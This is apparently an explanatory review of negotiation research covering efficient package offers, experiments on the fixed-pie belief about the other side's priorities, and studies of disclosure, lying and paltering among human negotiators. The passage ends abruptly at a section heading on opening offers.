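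Efficient agreements are sometimes possible even if the parties don't know the total gain from trade. In another example, Alice values one of two rugs at 0 and the other at 8, while Bob values one at 2 and the other at 10. If Bob prefers the rug that Alice values less, they should trade only that rug, for a gain of 10. Otherwise they should trade both, for a gain of 4. Suppose Alice values the first rug at 0 and offers to sell it alone for 5 or both rugs for 10. Bob takes the first rug if he values it at 10 and both if he values it at 2, which is efficient in each case. Jackson and colleagues show that bargaining with offers of this form has an efficient equilibrium. Alice has little reason to misstate which rug she values less, because she could end up selling the wrong one.

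Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no form of bargaining can be efficient for every possible set of values. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) shows that the best feasible procedure still secures at least half of the possible gains when two parties bargain over any finite list of agreements and their private information is independent. Packages can also help when the parties are unsure of each other's deadlines. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation* compares settling issues as a package, separately but in parallel, and one after another under this uncertainty, and finds that the package is best for both parties.

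### What happened in the laboratory

In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) combined the theory with laboratory experiments in which totals were known, approximately known or unknown. They found that efficient trade was possible despite substantial private information, but depended on a rich enough choice of offers. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024) also found that good agreements depended on package offers, but better information sometimes made agreement less likely in their experiment.

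The two projects ran at about the same time. Participants in the experiments by Jackson and colleagues could infer the total from the distribution of values, while Bochet and colleagues told some participants the total. Bochet and colleagues say the work by Jackson and colleagues focused on communication and the number of items.

Participants at the University of Valencia bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over three items. The buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item were equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 33, so about half of the items were worth trading. Participants could make, accept or withdraw offers at any time, but they couldn't talk. After the first minute, the negotiation had a 4% chance of breaking down every ten seconds. Each person played ten rounds with changing partners and earned €28 on average.

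The main experiment had 510 participants and six versions, which combined three levels of information with two kinds of offer. Participants knew only their own values, or their own values and the largest possible joint gain, or everything. They could make offers either on any combination of items or only on single items. (Another 420 people took part in versions with take-it-or-leave-it offers or with imprecise information.)

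With private values, theory predicts that items with a joint gain of 8 or less will not sell, because 8 is about a quarter of the range of values. Knowing the total should solve this problem, but only if traders can make package offers. The next table shows the share of worthwhile items that participants traded. Package offers made no significant difference when participants knew only their own values or knew everything, so Bochet and colleagues combined the results for the two kinds of offer in those cases.

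| | Own values only | Total known, single items | Total known, packages allowed | Everything known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items with a gain of 8 or less | 57% | 54% | 72% | 81% |
| All worthwhile items | 76% | 72% | 79% | 82% |

The first row fits the theory fairly well. Telling participants the total made little difference when they had to price items separately, but with package offers, participants who were told the total did almost as well as those who knew everything. The benefit of packages came entirely from negotiations with at least two items worth trading, as the theory predicts. But the theory overstated the harm from private information, since participants who knew only their own values still traded more than half of the items that it predicts will not sell.

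The results for valuable items went the other way. When an item's gain was above 15, participants who knew only their own values traded it 91% of the time. The rate was 85% for those who knew the total and could use packages, and 79% for those who knew everything.

These two effects cancelled out. Bochet and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of the possible joint gain that participants realised. It was between 75% and 82% in all six versions, with no significant differences, and if anything it was highest when participants knew only their own values. Even participants who knew everything left about a fifth of the possible gain unrealised. Better information helped when the total was below about 25 points and hurt when it was above. So although package offers helped people trade items with small gains, the experiment doesn't show that they increased the overall gain.

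### Why knowing more led to more failures

Participants who knew the total gain could see what share of it an offer would give them, and some held out for more and risked ending without a deal. Those who didn't know the total couldn't tell whether a price gave them half of the gain or a tenth, and had less to argue about.

Bochet and colleagues tested this explanation with two tasks after the bargaining. Participants chose among lotteries that differed in risk, and proposed how to divide €5 with another person, who could reject the proposal. About 30% proposed to keep more than half. In the versions where participants knew the total, pairs with a higher tolerance for risk agreed less often, and so did pairs in which at least one person had proposed to keep more than half. Neither trait made a noticeable difference when participants knew only their own values. These are correlations, and the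 bargaining might have influenced behavior in the later tasks, though Bochet and colleagues found no sign that earnings or the version of the experiment affected it.

In the theory of Jackson and colleagues, the two sides' known patience determines how they divide the gains, so neither has a reason to hold out. The participants often divided them by convention. They tended to take turns making offers, and most often narrowed the gap by naming a price halfway between their own last offer and the other side's. The odds of acceptance were about four times as high for these offers as for others. A halfway price isn't necessarily fair. If a package is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10, and the buyer has offered 12 and the seller has asked for 20, meeting halfway at 16 gives the buyer 14 and the seller 6. But meeting halfway on price doesn't change what is in the package, so it avoids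 the waste that meeting halfway on every issue can cause.

### The risk of starting with easy items

Participants usually began with offers on single items, often the ones that seemed most promising, and moved to packages later. This order can destroy the knowledge that makes packages work, though many negotiators would consider it sensible.

In one of Bochet and colleagues' examples, with its numbers multiplied by 100, a buyer values items A, B and C at 50 each. They cost the seller 40, 90 and 40, so the parties should trade A and C, for a joint gain of 20. The buyer knows the size of this gain but not the seller's costs. If he can make one final offer, he can subtract 20 from his own value for each package and offer 30 for any single item, 80 for any pair or 130 for all three. Only the offer for A and C covers the seller's costs, so she accepts 80 for that pair, or slightly more if she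 won't trade without a profit.

Suppose they instead begin with A and agree on a price of 45. The buyer now knows that A cost the seller 45 or less, so the gain on that item could be anything from 5 to 20, and the remaining gain anything from 0 to 15. He can no longer demand a share of a known total, and the parties have to bargain over C much as they would over a single object.

The participants also asked for too much in their package offers. According to the theory, a proposer who knows the total should demand the same share of it whatever the package. On average, participants who knew the total demanded about 52% of it when they offered a single item, 61% when they offered two and 78% when they offered three. They needed several rounds to lower these demands. When Bochet and colleagues allowed only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, packages made no difference, although the theory predicts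 that they work there too.

### When neither side knows the better solution

So far, each party has known its own values, and the difficulty has been to combine what the two know. In the model by Chang and colleagues, two equally ignorant parties investigate an untried alternative together, then divide any gain according to their bargaining power. Chang and colleagues introduce the model with the story of the two sisters and the orange, but the story doesn't quite fit, because each sister knew what she wanted the orange for. A better example would be two firms considering a joint product that neither has tested.

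Each party pays its own costs of investigating, and these are lower for a party with more ability. Let G be the amount by which an investigation would raise the expected total, I the amount of information it requires, qᵢ the share of the gain that goes to party i, and aᵢ that party's ability. The investigation is worthwhile for party i if

qᵢG − I/aᵢ > 0, or equivalently aᵢqᵢ > I/G.

Chang and colleagues define a party's negotiation affinity as the product of its ability and bargaining power, aᵢqᵢ. If both parties have the same affinity, they want the same investigation. A party with a lower affinity than the other wants to spend less, and if its affinity is too low, it will not take part.

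For example, suppose an investigation would raise the expected total by 10 and cost each party 2. With equal bargaining power, each gains 5 and is 3 ahead after costs. If one party can claim 90% of the gain, the other gets only 1, which doesn't cover its costs, so it refuses to investigate. The stronger party then gets nothing, whereas with equal power it would have been 3 ahead. In the rug example, a bargaining advantage affects only how the parties divide the 14. Here it can prevent the gain, because the weaker party has to pay its costs before the gain is divided.

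The stronger party could offer to pay the weaker party for its time. A payment of 2 would leave the weaker party 1 ahead and the stronger one 5 ahead. Chang and colleagues find that allowing such payments benefits both parties only if their affinities are far apart. They mention that such payments are rare in practice, apart from those for attending timeshare sales meetings. They also consider ruling out money. Bargaining power then no longer discourages the search, but the parties may reject an alternative that would raise the total, because the one who gains from it can't compensate the one who loses. The net effect can still be positive.

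### Who knows the total, and what money does

Bochet and colleagues give the example of a dean who is hiring a professor. Both have a good idea of how much they would gain from working together. But the professor doesn't know whether the dean can more easily adjust the salary or the teaching load, and the dean doesn't know which the professor cares about more. Bochet and colleagues also suggest that delay can reveal the total gain, because a party willing to bear the costs of waiting probably expects a large one, though its patience doesn't show where the gain would come from.

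Jackson and colleagues see possible support for their theory in how rarely unions and employers fail to agree. They cite figures from the economist John Kennan showing that strikes never took up more than half of one percent of working days in the United States in any year between 1948 and 2005. This shows that the two sides usually reach an agreement without a long stoppage, but not that the agreement is efficient, because a union and an employer who meet halfway on every issue also avoid a strike.

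The assumption is hardest to defend when there are few issues. In the example of A and B, the best agreement totals 88 points if B ranks issue 2 first and 72 if he ranks issue 1 first, so if A knew the total, she would know his ranking. With many issues, she could know the total without knowing B's priorities, but only if his priorities on different issues are largely independent. If a shortage of cash makes B care more about every issue that involves early payment, adding more such issues does little to help A predict the total.

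The theory also relies on money. Because Bob can pay, Alice can gain exactly 7 from any package. Because they both know the total, she also knows that Bob will get the other 7 if he chooses well. A and B have only their two issues to exchange. A can still let B choose among all agreements worth at least 36 points to her, which is what she would get from the compromise. If B ranks issue 2 first, he picks (i, iii) and they get 44 each. If he ranks issue 1 first, he picks the compromise. Both outcomes are efficient, even though no money changes hands and A doesn't know B's ranking beforehand.

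If A insists on 44, a B who ranks issue 2 first still accepts, but a B who ranks issue 1 first can get at most 28 and refuses. A can't make up the difference in cash, and she doesn't know in advance how much she can safely demand. Even her more modest offer shows B that issue 1 matters more to her, and he may use this to ask for more instead of choosing from what she has offered.

Jackson and colleagues argue that parties can come close to efficiency without money if they have enough issues to trade. In their example, two partners must divide ten tasks equally. Alice ranks the tasks from 1, her favourite, to 10, and lets Bob decide who does what, as long as her five tasks have an average rank of 4. Bob can take her favourite task, but only if he gives her the tasks she ranks second to sixth. A random division would give each of them an expected average of 5.5, and if their five favourites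 were completely different, each could have an average of 3. Alice's demand is reasonable if their tastes differ enough. If they rank the tasks identically, it leaves Bob with an average of 7, which is worse than he could expect from drawing lots.

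## Experiments on what negotiators believe about the other side's priorities

In the theories so far, A doesn't know how B ranks the issues, but she knows his ranking may differ from hers. Many real negotiators don't realize this, because they hold the fixed-pie belief. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) gives an example from the Cold War. Floyd Spence, an American congressman, reasoned that the Soviet Union would accept an arms treaty only if it served Soviet interests, and that such a treaty couldn't also serve American interests.

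Under this belief, A assumes that B wants the opposite outcome on every issue and that whatever matters most to her also matters most to him. In the example of A and B, she would be right that he wants the opposite outcomes but could be wrong about his priorities. On a compatible issue, where both parties want the same outcome, she would be wrong about which outcome he wants.

### How researchers measure the belief

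In the usual experiment, each participant gets a private table of points, much like those for A and B, and is told to earn as many points as possible. In *Emotions as strategic information*, Pietroni, van Kleef and colleagues (2008) asked students to play a seller of computers at a fixed price. The students had to negotiate the quality of the monitor, worth up to 17 points to them, and of the hard disk, worth up to 33. They knew only that the buyer's table differed from their own. Other tasks have as many as eight issues, and some include compatible ones.

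To find out what participants believe, researchers hand them a table without any points and ask them to fill in the other side's. If A held the fixed-pie belief, she would simply reverse her own numbers:

| | Option i | Option ii | Option iii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: A's own points | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| Issue 1: A's fixed-pie guess for B | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Issue 1: B's true points | 4 | 12 | 20 |
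| Issue 2: A's own points | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Issue 2: A's fixed-pie guess for B | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Issue 2: B's true points | 8 | 24 | 40 |

Pietroni and colleagues score the answers with a method based on Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*. For each issue, they add up the differences between the participant's own points and the guesses, and ignore the sign of the result. The score is the sum over all issues:

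score = Σ (issues) | Σ (options) (own points − guessed points) |

A's fixed-pie guess gives differences of 72 − 72 on issue 1 and 36 − 36 on issue 2, so she scores 0. If she had guessed correctly, the differences would be 72 − 36 and 36 − 72, and she would score 36 + 36 = 72, ignoring signs.

This score measures beliefs about how much each issue matters to the other side, but not about which options the other side prefers. If A thought B wanted option i on both issues just as much as she did, she would copy her own table and also score 0. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether participants recognise a compatible issue. Pietroni and colleagues also asked the students directly which issue mattered more to the buyer.

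### How quickly negotiators learn

Thompson and Hastie found in two studies that most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports signs of this assumption in participants' numerical estimates, ratings and think-aloud comments.

Many participants then corrected their fixed-pie belief, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. Participants' beliefs after five minutes predicted their results, but their beliefs before the talks did not. Starting with the fixed-pie belief may therefore do little harm if a negotiator drops it quickly. Timing could matter because parties who settle some issues early have fewer left to trade. But skilled negotiators may both learn faster and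 bargain better, so learning early may not have caused the higher earnings.

Pietroni and colleagues controlled what 98 students could learn about a buyer's priorities. A computer played the buyer, reacting to the students' offers with happiness or anger about each issue while always asking for a better deal. For some students, the buyer was happy about the hard disk and angry about the monitor, which suggested that the monitor mattered more to the buyer. These students held the fixed-pie belief less strongly than students whose buyer reacted the same way to both issues. They also distinguished more between the two issues in their demands, asking for more on the disk than on the monitor.

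When the buyer was instead angry about the disk and happy about the monitor, the belief grew stronger. These students even demanded more on the monitor than on the disk, although the disk was worth more to them. A second experiment, with 64 students, replaced the written reactions with photographs of an angry or happy face and had similar results. But people tend to concede to an angry counterpart and hold firm with a happy one, so the reactions may have changed the demands directly as well as through the students' beliefs. The experimenters also stopped the bargaining after a few rounds, so there were no final agreements to compare.

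### Missing a shared interest

Many of Thompson and Hastie's participants failed to notice that they and the other side wanted the same thing. This error appeared unrelated to the error about weights, so a negotiator who avoids one may still make the other.

Suppose A and B must also settle issue 3, on which option i is worth 10 points to each of them, option ii 5 and option iii nothing. If each assumes that the other wants iii, they may compromise on ii and lose 5 points each. Bazerman describes a company that wants to train its employees to do more kinds of work, and employees who want the training for job security. An employee who expects management to resist may settle for less training than both sides want.

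Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements, which are worse for both parties than another readily available agreement, were pervasive. Not all were due to ignorance, since people sometimes settled for less even when they realised that their interests were compatible.

Bazerman describes a simulation by the psychologist Leigh Thompson in which two of the eight issues were compatible, meaning that both sides preferred the same outcome. In 39% of pairs, the parties failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two issues. Since each pair had two chances to fail, the average failure rate for a single issue was between 20% and 39%. Even the parties who did agree on the best outcome often thought they had beaten the other side. They still didn't know what the other side wanted, and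 may have overestimated their own powers of persuasion.

### Where the belief comes from

Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False consensus, stereotypic cues, and the perception of integrative potential in negotiation*, argue that negotiators use their own preferences as a guide to other people's, an instance of what psychologists call false consensus. A negotiator who cares most about one issue assumes the other side does too, and expects a fight over it. Bottom and Paese tested this by giving some participants a stereotype of the other party to use instead of their own preferences. These participants expected that both sides could gain, and they reached highly efficient agreements very quickly.

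Surprisingly, when a stereotype misrepresented the other party's preferences, agreements were no less efficient than those of participants who had no stereotype. Perhaps the stereotype helped mainly by getting people to look for trades. Any stereotype that suggests the two sides have different priorities gives a negotiator a reason to propose a trade. If B rejects A's first proposal, A can try another, and in a laboratory the rejection usually does her little harm.

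*Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* (Chambers and De Dreu, 2014) reports three experiments that further support projection. Participants thought that the issues most important to them were also more important to their opponent, whatever the opponent's actual interests. They became more accurate when the experimenters directed their attention to the opponent's interests instead of their own. According to a HuffPost account of the research, participants who had points at stake on an issue assumed that their opponent wanted the opposite outcome, even if both wanted the same one. When they had nothing at stake, they judged the opponent's points accurately.

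Projection can't be the whole explanation, however. If A only assumed that B was like her, she would expect him to want the same outcome as her on every issue. Projection explains why she misjudges how much weight he gives each issue, but to misjudge which outcome he wants, she must also assume that their interests conflict. Separate causes would fit Thompson and Hastie's finding that the two errors are unrelated.

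Researchers have also disagreed about how the belief leads to poor agreements. A may never receive the information that would correct it, because she doesn't ask and B doesn't say. Or she may receive the information and misread it. Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft (1995), in *"Fixed pie" a la mode*, tested both possibilities in two experiments and found evidence for each. Better information should therefore help, but some negotiators will still misread it.

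*They saw a negotiation* found that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators themselves to notice compatible interests, although both had heard the same conversation. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the negotiators' misreading, because greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who had taken a side less accurate.

People also judge the same proposal differently depending on who they think made it. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked two groups about an arms-reduction proposal. Among those who heard it came from Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it greatly favoured the Soviet Union. Among those who thought it came from Ronald Reagan, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union. Some suspicion was reasonable, since Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something that hurt his own country.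 But a proposal that is good for one side has to be bad for the other only if their interests are completely opposed.

### Guessing what the other side got

Negotiators show less of the fixed-pie belief when they look back at their own agreements. In one role-playing simulation, participants estimated afterwards how much the agreement had been worth to the other side. Only a minority answered as if the pie were fixed. Participants' estimates generally fitted better with the assumption that both sides had earned the same amount, whether or not the task allowed joint gains.

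If A and B agree on the trade, A gets 44 points, and the two assumptions lead her to different guesses about B's score. If she believes the pie is fixed at 72, she will guess that B got 28. If she assumes equal shares, she will guess 44, which is correct, but she could guess this without knowing anything about his priorities. After a compromise, both assumptions lead to a guess of 36, so her answer wouldn't show which one she had made.

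A follow-up study asked participants about a range of hypothetical agreements. Its results suggested that people see negotiation as dividing a fixed pie, but believe their own agreement divided it about equally. The researchers did not use the blank payoff table because they found it seriously flawed for their purpose.

In the role-playing simulation, the accuracy of participants' estimates had little relation to their earnings. This conflicts with Thompson and Hastie's results, possibly because the researchers measured different things at different times. Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators' beliefs after five minutes, when they could still use what they had learned, predicted earnings. A correct estimate at the end may come from assuming equal shares, or from working out the other side's priorities too late to propose a better trade. Even early knowledge may not raise A's earnings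 if B claims most of the extra value.

### More people and more issues

Most of these experiments involve two people, but real negotiations often involve more. Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, found in three studies that negotiators held the fixed-pie belief less strongly when there were more than two parties. Montgomery (2020) explains in *Research* that the first study compared pairs with groups of three and measured the belief after participants had prepared but before they negotiated. The larger groups then used more cooperative strategies. Their agreements were about as efficient as those of the pairs, although their negotiations were more complicated.

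Traavik (2011), in *Is bigger better?*, found the opposite in an experiment with 182 participants. Groups of four held the fixed-pie belief more strongly than pairs, even though they shared more information about their priorities. They also earned fewer points and were less satisfied. The three studies by Kern and colleagues are stronger evidence than a single experiment, but the effect may depend on the task or on the exact number of parties. The larger groups did not reach better agreements than the pairs in either project.

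Adding people to the same side may be more useful. In two experiments, *Team negotiation* compared teams with individuals bargaining alone. When at least one party was a team, the parties exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned higher joint profit.

More issues create more opportunities for trade and, in theory, make the total gain easier to predict, but they also give negotiators more to keep track of. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared joint gains across earlier studies, using data from 38,063 negotiations. The number of issues made no significant difference to joint gains when there were three or fewer. Beyond three, joint gains fell as the number of issues rose, although talks did not break down more often.

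The studies used different tasks, so something other than the number of issues could have contributed to the decline. The analysis also doesn't show whether people with more issues had less accurate beliefs or simply found it harder to act on them. Still, it is a reason to doubt that negotiators can exploit dozens of issues as easily as Alice and Bob do in the theory of package offers.

### When outcomes are uncertain too

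In the experiments described so far, participants knew exactly what every option was worth to them. A real supplier, however, may negotiate a higher price without knowing how many units it will sell. This uncertainty about outcomes can exist even if both parties know each other's priorities perfectly.

Schauer and colleagues searched thousands of articles and found only four experiments on how uncertain outcomes affect logrolling. They then ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 253 pairs. In every condition, participants saw only their own payoffs, so they began without knowing the other side's priorities. The experimenters varied whether an option paid a guaranteed number of points or gave a chance at a larger number, keeping the average payoff the same.

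Uncertain outcomes might conceivably make trades easier to find. Two options worth 80 and 100 points for certain are 20 points apart. If each has only a 70% chance of yielding its points, they have to be worth about 114 and 143 to have the same averages, which puts them 29 points apart. The larger gap could make it more obvious which issues matter. But negotiators may focus more on the risk and meet halfway to reduce it.

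The results favoured the second possibility. The next table shows where pairs' average joint outcomes fell on a scale from full compromise (0%) to the best possible trade (100%).

| Experiment | Certain outcomes | Uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (32 pairs) | 70% | 7% |
| 2 (123 pairs) | 52% | 42% |
| 3 (98 pairs) | 52% | 37% if options differed in value, 23% if they differed in probability |

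The effect in experiment 1 was very large, at about 1.5 standard deviations, but the design explains part of it. For half of the issues, each party's high priorities had uncertain outcomes and its low priorities had certain ones. To logroll, both parties had to give up safe points in return for risky ones. Schauer and colleagues counted risky points at their average value, so they would score a compromise as inefficient even if both parties disliked risk and were willing to accept fewer points on average for certainty.

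In experiment 2, the outcomes on each issue were either certain for both parties or uncertain for both. The effect was much smaller, with certainty accounting for 8.5% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors. Whether the chances of success were above or below 50% made no significant difference, nor did how widely they varied.

Experiment 3 is a better test of whether people were just avoiding risk. In one version, all the options on an issue had the same probability of paying out, so a party couldn't improve its chances by choosing a different option. These pairs still did about half a standard deviation worse than pairs with certain outcomes. Schauer and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may make people less concerned about the other side's interests. Pairs did worst when the options differed only in probability, but the difference between the two uncertain versions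 was small enough to be due to chance.

Uncertain outcomes may also make priorities harder to infer. In experiment 2, participants wrote their first proposals before the bargaining began. In these proposals, each pair conceded an average total of 9.6 steps on the uncertain issues and 5.7 on the certain ones, although both sets offered the same possible gains. If B concedes early because he wants a safer result, A may conclude that B doesn't care about the issue.

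In recordings of experiment 1, participants talked less often about the importance of uncertain issues than of certain ones, but only the information about uncertain issues predicted better agreements.

### What assigned points leave out

In all these experiments, researchers tell participants what their own priorities are. This lets the researchers check each participant's guesses about the other side against a correct answer, but real negotiators have to work out their own priorities. A buyer has to estimate what a week's delay would cost her before she can compare it with a discount, and she may change her mind during the talks. If she isn't sure of her priorities, the other side can't learn them just by asking her.

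Experimenters also build joint gains into most of the tasks, so participants who assume a fixed pie are wrong. Pietroni and colleagues point out that the belief can be correct, for example when the parties negotiate over a single issue that they value equally. A would also be right to assume a fixed pie if B ranked issue 1 first. The experiments show that people often start with this belief and may be slow to give it up. How often it misleads them outside the laboratory depends on how often the other side's priorities differ from theirs.

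Many of the participants are students, including 92% of the sample in the second experiment by Schauer and colleagues and 99% in the third. These students took part for course credit or a few euros, plus a chance to win a prize. A purchasing manager who deals with the same supplier every year may know its priorities much better, or may have held the same mistaken idea of them for years. Bazerman reports that when executives are asked why they missed trades in a simulated negotiation, they say they didn't know the trades were possible. Business experience evidently doesn't always remove the fixed-pie belief, though these executives were also bargaining over an invented case.

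## Experiments on asking, disclosing and misleading

A and B could clear up most of their mistakes about each other's priorities by asking or telling. Theorists had long expected such exchanges to lead to better agreements, but Thompson (1991) noted in *Information exchange in negotiation* an apparent lack of evidence that they did. To test the idea, she instructed both parties in her first experiment to provide information about their interests, or instructed both to ask about the other's. In the second, she gave such an instruction to only one member of each pair.

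Both methods made participants' judgments of the other side more accurate and increased joint gains, even when only one member of the pair had instructions. This makes sense because each party already knows its own priorities, so only one has to learn the other's to propose a trade.

Participants who provided information did no worse than their opponents, so the listeners didn't capture all of the extra value. Participants with more accurate beliefs did much better, which suggests that the information helped by correcting their beliefs. But an instruction to ask about interests may also lead participants to expect that there is something worth finding. The listeners could have used the information against the speakers, but they may not have known how.

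### When the listener has more experience

Eight years later, Thompson and three colleagues presented a less comforting model in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*. It predicts how well negotiators do from their experience, the structure of the task and the size of the rewards. If the parties' interests are mostly opposed, experienced negotiators should beat naive ones, especially when they know the other side's preferences and have a lot to gain. If the task mainly offers chances to trade concessions, knowing the other side's preferences should instead raise joint gain.

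In two experiments, one small and one large, participants who revealed their preferences did worse as a result. Experienced negotiators did much better than naive ones, particularly when interests were opposed and the rewards were large.

The example of A and B shows why the task matters. If B ranks issue 1 first, as A does, nothing she tells him can raise their total, but once he knows that she cares most about issue 1, he can hold out on it and present a small concession as a large one. If he ranks issue 2 first, the same disclosure can lead them to the trade. Thompson's earlier experiments measured success by whether the parties found such trades, so the two sets of results are compatible. A has to decide whether to disclose before she knows which issue B ranks first.

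### Pretending to disagree

A compatible issue gives a dishonest negotiator a particularly good opportunity. On issue 3, for example, A and B both want option i, which is worth 10 points to each of them. Suppose that B realises this but A doesn't. He says that he wants option iii, then reluctantly lets her have option i in return for 4 points' worth of cash or concessions on another issue. She ends up with 6 points and he ends up with 14, whereas each would have had 10 if he had been honest.

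A may be happy with this. She is a point better off than if neither had noticed their shared interest and they had settled on option ii. They still gain from option i, but B's lie changes how they divide that gain.

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants in a simulated negotiation used this trick in 28% of their negotiations. Some misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the other side made a favourable offer, as B would if A offered him the 4 points without his asking. The simulation included a compatible issue, so the 28% measures how often people took the opportunity, not how often it arises in real negotiations.

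The trick was more common among negotiators who cared mainly about their own results, and less common when both parties had realised that they wanted the same thing. It led to favourable outcomes. How much a negotiator aimed to get predicted these outcomes better than how accurately they understood the other side. In Thompson's experiments, by contrast, accuracy was strongly related to performance. Perhaps accuracy matters most for finding joint gains, and ambition for claiming them.

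The fixed-pie belief makes such lies easy to believe, because A already expects B to want the opposite. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, apply the same reasoning to priorities. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values each piece of fruit at $5, while she values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing. If he takes the oranges and one apple, they get $20 each. But if she tells him that she likes all fruit equally, he thinks it fair to take the three oranges and leave her the three apples, which gives him $15 and her $30.

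Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie. The liar claims to have exactly the same priorities as the other side, just as B did when he told A that issue 1 mattered most to him. They tested how people react to it by asking 75 participants to read a conversation about dividing fruit and imagine that they were one of the negotiators. Everyone received the same offer, but the opponent's statements differed:

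| What the opponent said about its own priorities | Participants who accepted the offer | Average fairness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the same priorities as the participant | 88% | 3.7 |
| Honestly stated different priorities | 58% | 2.8 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.0 |

Participants trusted the liar as much as the honest opponent. The honest opponent did worse because participants could see that there was more to share and it was keeping most of the extra. The experiment didn't include an honest opponent who made a fairer offer, so it doesn't show that honesty is a disadvantage for someone who is willing to share. The negotiation was also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake.

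### Misleading with true statements

B can mislead A without lying. Suppose A asks B whether the delivery date matters more to him than the price, and he replies that his firm lost its biggest customer last year because of a late delivery. This is true, but the firm has since built up its stock, and he now cares mainly about the price. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

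In one survey, 184 executives on an advanced negotiation course reported how often they misled people in each of three ways. About 52% said they paltered (used true statements to mislead) in some or most of their negotiations, 57% said they failed to correct a mistaken belief, and 21% said they made false statements. The last figure could be too low, because the executives may have been reluctant to admit to outright lies. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, and 5% thought so when they made false statements.

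Some people will accept a lower chance of earning money to avoid an outright lie. In an online experiment, 550 participants had to say whether a used car they were selling had ever had problems. A truthful answer gave them a 30% chance of selling the car and earning a bonus. One group could instead lie, for an 80% chance, and 55% did so. The other group could palter, which means misleading someone with true statements, for only a 60% chance, and 71% did so.

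Paltering works almost as well as lying in a face-to-face negotiation. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students sell land that was worth much more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially. A trained assistant played the buyer and always had commercial plans. The students asked about the buyer's plans, then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. Their cash bonus depended on the result. The next table gives the averages for each kind of answer.

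| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated once the seller knew the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Said the firm had only ever developed residential property | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Falsely said the land was for residential use | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, sellers whose buyer had lied or paltered were much less willing to negotiate with the same person again.

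In a further experiment, 98 pairs bargained online over similar land, and the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to be honest. Among buyers who reached an agreement, those told to palter earned 16% more. But 15% of the pairs with a buyer told to palter failed to agree, compared with 2% of the others, and when these failures were included, the two groups of buyers earned almost the same. The comparison is imperfect because a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. When Rogers and colleagues compared pairs by what the buyer actually said, the difference in failures was no longer significant.

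The palterers also underestimated how much offence they would cause. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own honesty at 5.0 on average, while the sellers, who had by then learned the truth, rated it at 2.8.

These negotiations were about price alone, and the buyers misled the sellers about a fact, not about priorities. Misleading someone about priorities may be safer, because a seller will eventually see a shopping centre on her old land, but A may never find out which issue mattered more to B. The professional rules are also looser. Gratch and colleagues point out that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but doesn't count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

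### Trust and motives

A is more likely to disclose her priorities if she trusts B, and she will gain more from doing so if he deserves her trust. *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations* (Kong, Dirks and Ferrin, 2014) combined results from 38 samples of people who negotiated in pairs. Negotiators who trusted the other side behaved more cooperatively, for example by sharing information about their preferences, and used fewer competitive tactics. Trust had a correlation of 0.26 with joint gain (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but only 0.10 with the trusting party's own earnings.

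The difference arises because trust affects a negotiator's own earnings in opposing ways. Trust is associated with cooperation, which raises the two sides' combined earnings. But cooperative negotiators tended to earn slightly less, and competitive ones slightly more, so the other side evidently receives much of what trust adds. Only four samples measured the relationship between cooperation and a negotiator's own earnings, and only two measured it for competitiveness, so neither figure is very reliable.

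The correlation between trust and joint gain was 0.37 in studies that measured the trust shared by a pair, and 0.20 in studies that measured one person's trust. Kong and colleagues estimate that the correlation rises from 0.09 when the parties can't trade concessions on any issue to 0.39 when they can trade on every issue. This fits the results of the information-dilemma experiments, in which people lost the most by disclosing information when their interests were opposed.

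Even these modest correlations may overstate how much trust helps. Many researchers measured trust during or after the negotiation, when a good agreement could have made people more trusting. In laboratory studies that measured or created trust beforehand, its correlation with joint gain was 0.11, compared with 0.28 in the others.

Negotiators' motives affect whether they learn anything from exchanging information. O'Connor (1997), in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, compared pairs who wanted to cooperate with pairs in which each person cared only about their own result. The cooperative pairs shared information about their priorities and used it to reach agreement, and those who exchanged more understood each other better. The individualistic pairs shared little, and those who exchanged more did not understand each other better. They may have misled each other or not believed what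 they heard.

Thompson's instructions may therefore have worked partly because participants had no particular reason to doubt the answers. A negotiator who asks a rival about its priorities can't count on the same improvement.

### What an opening offer gives away

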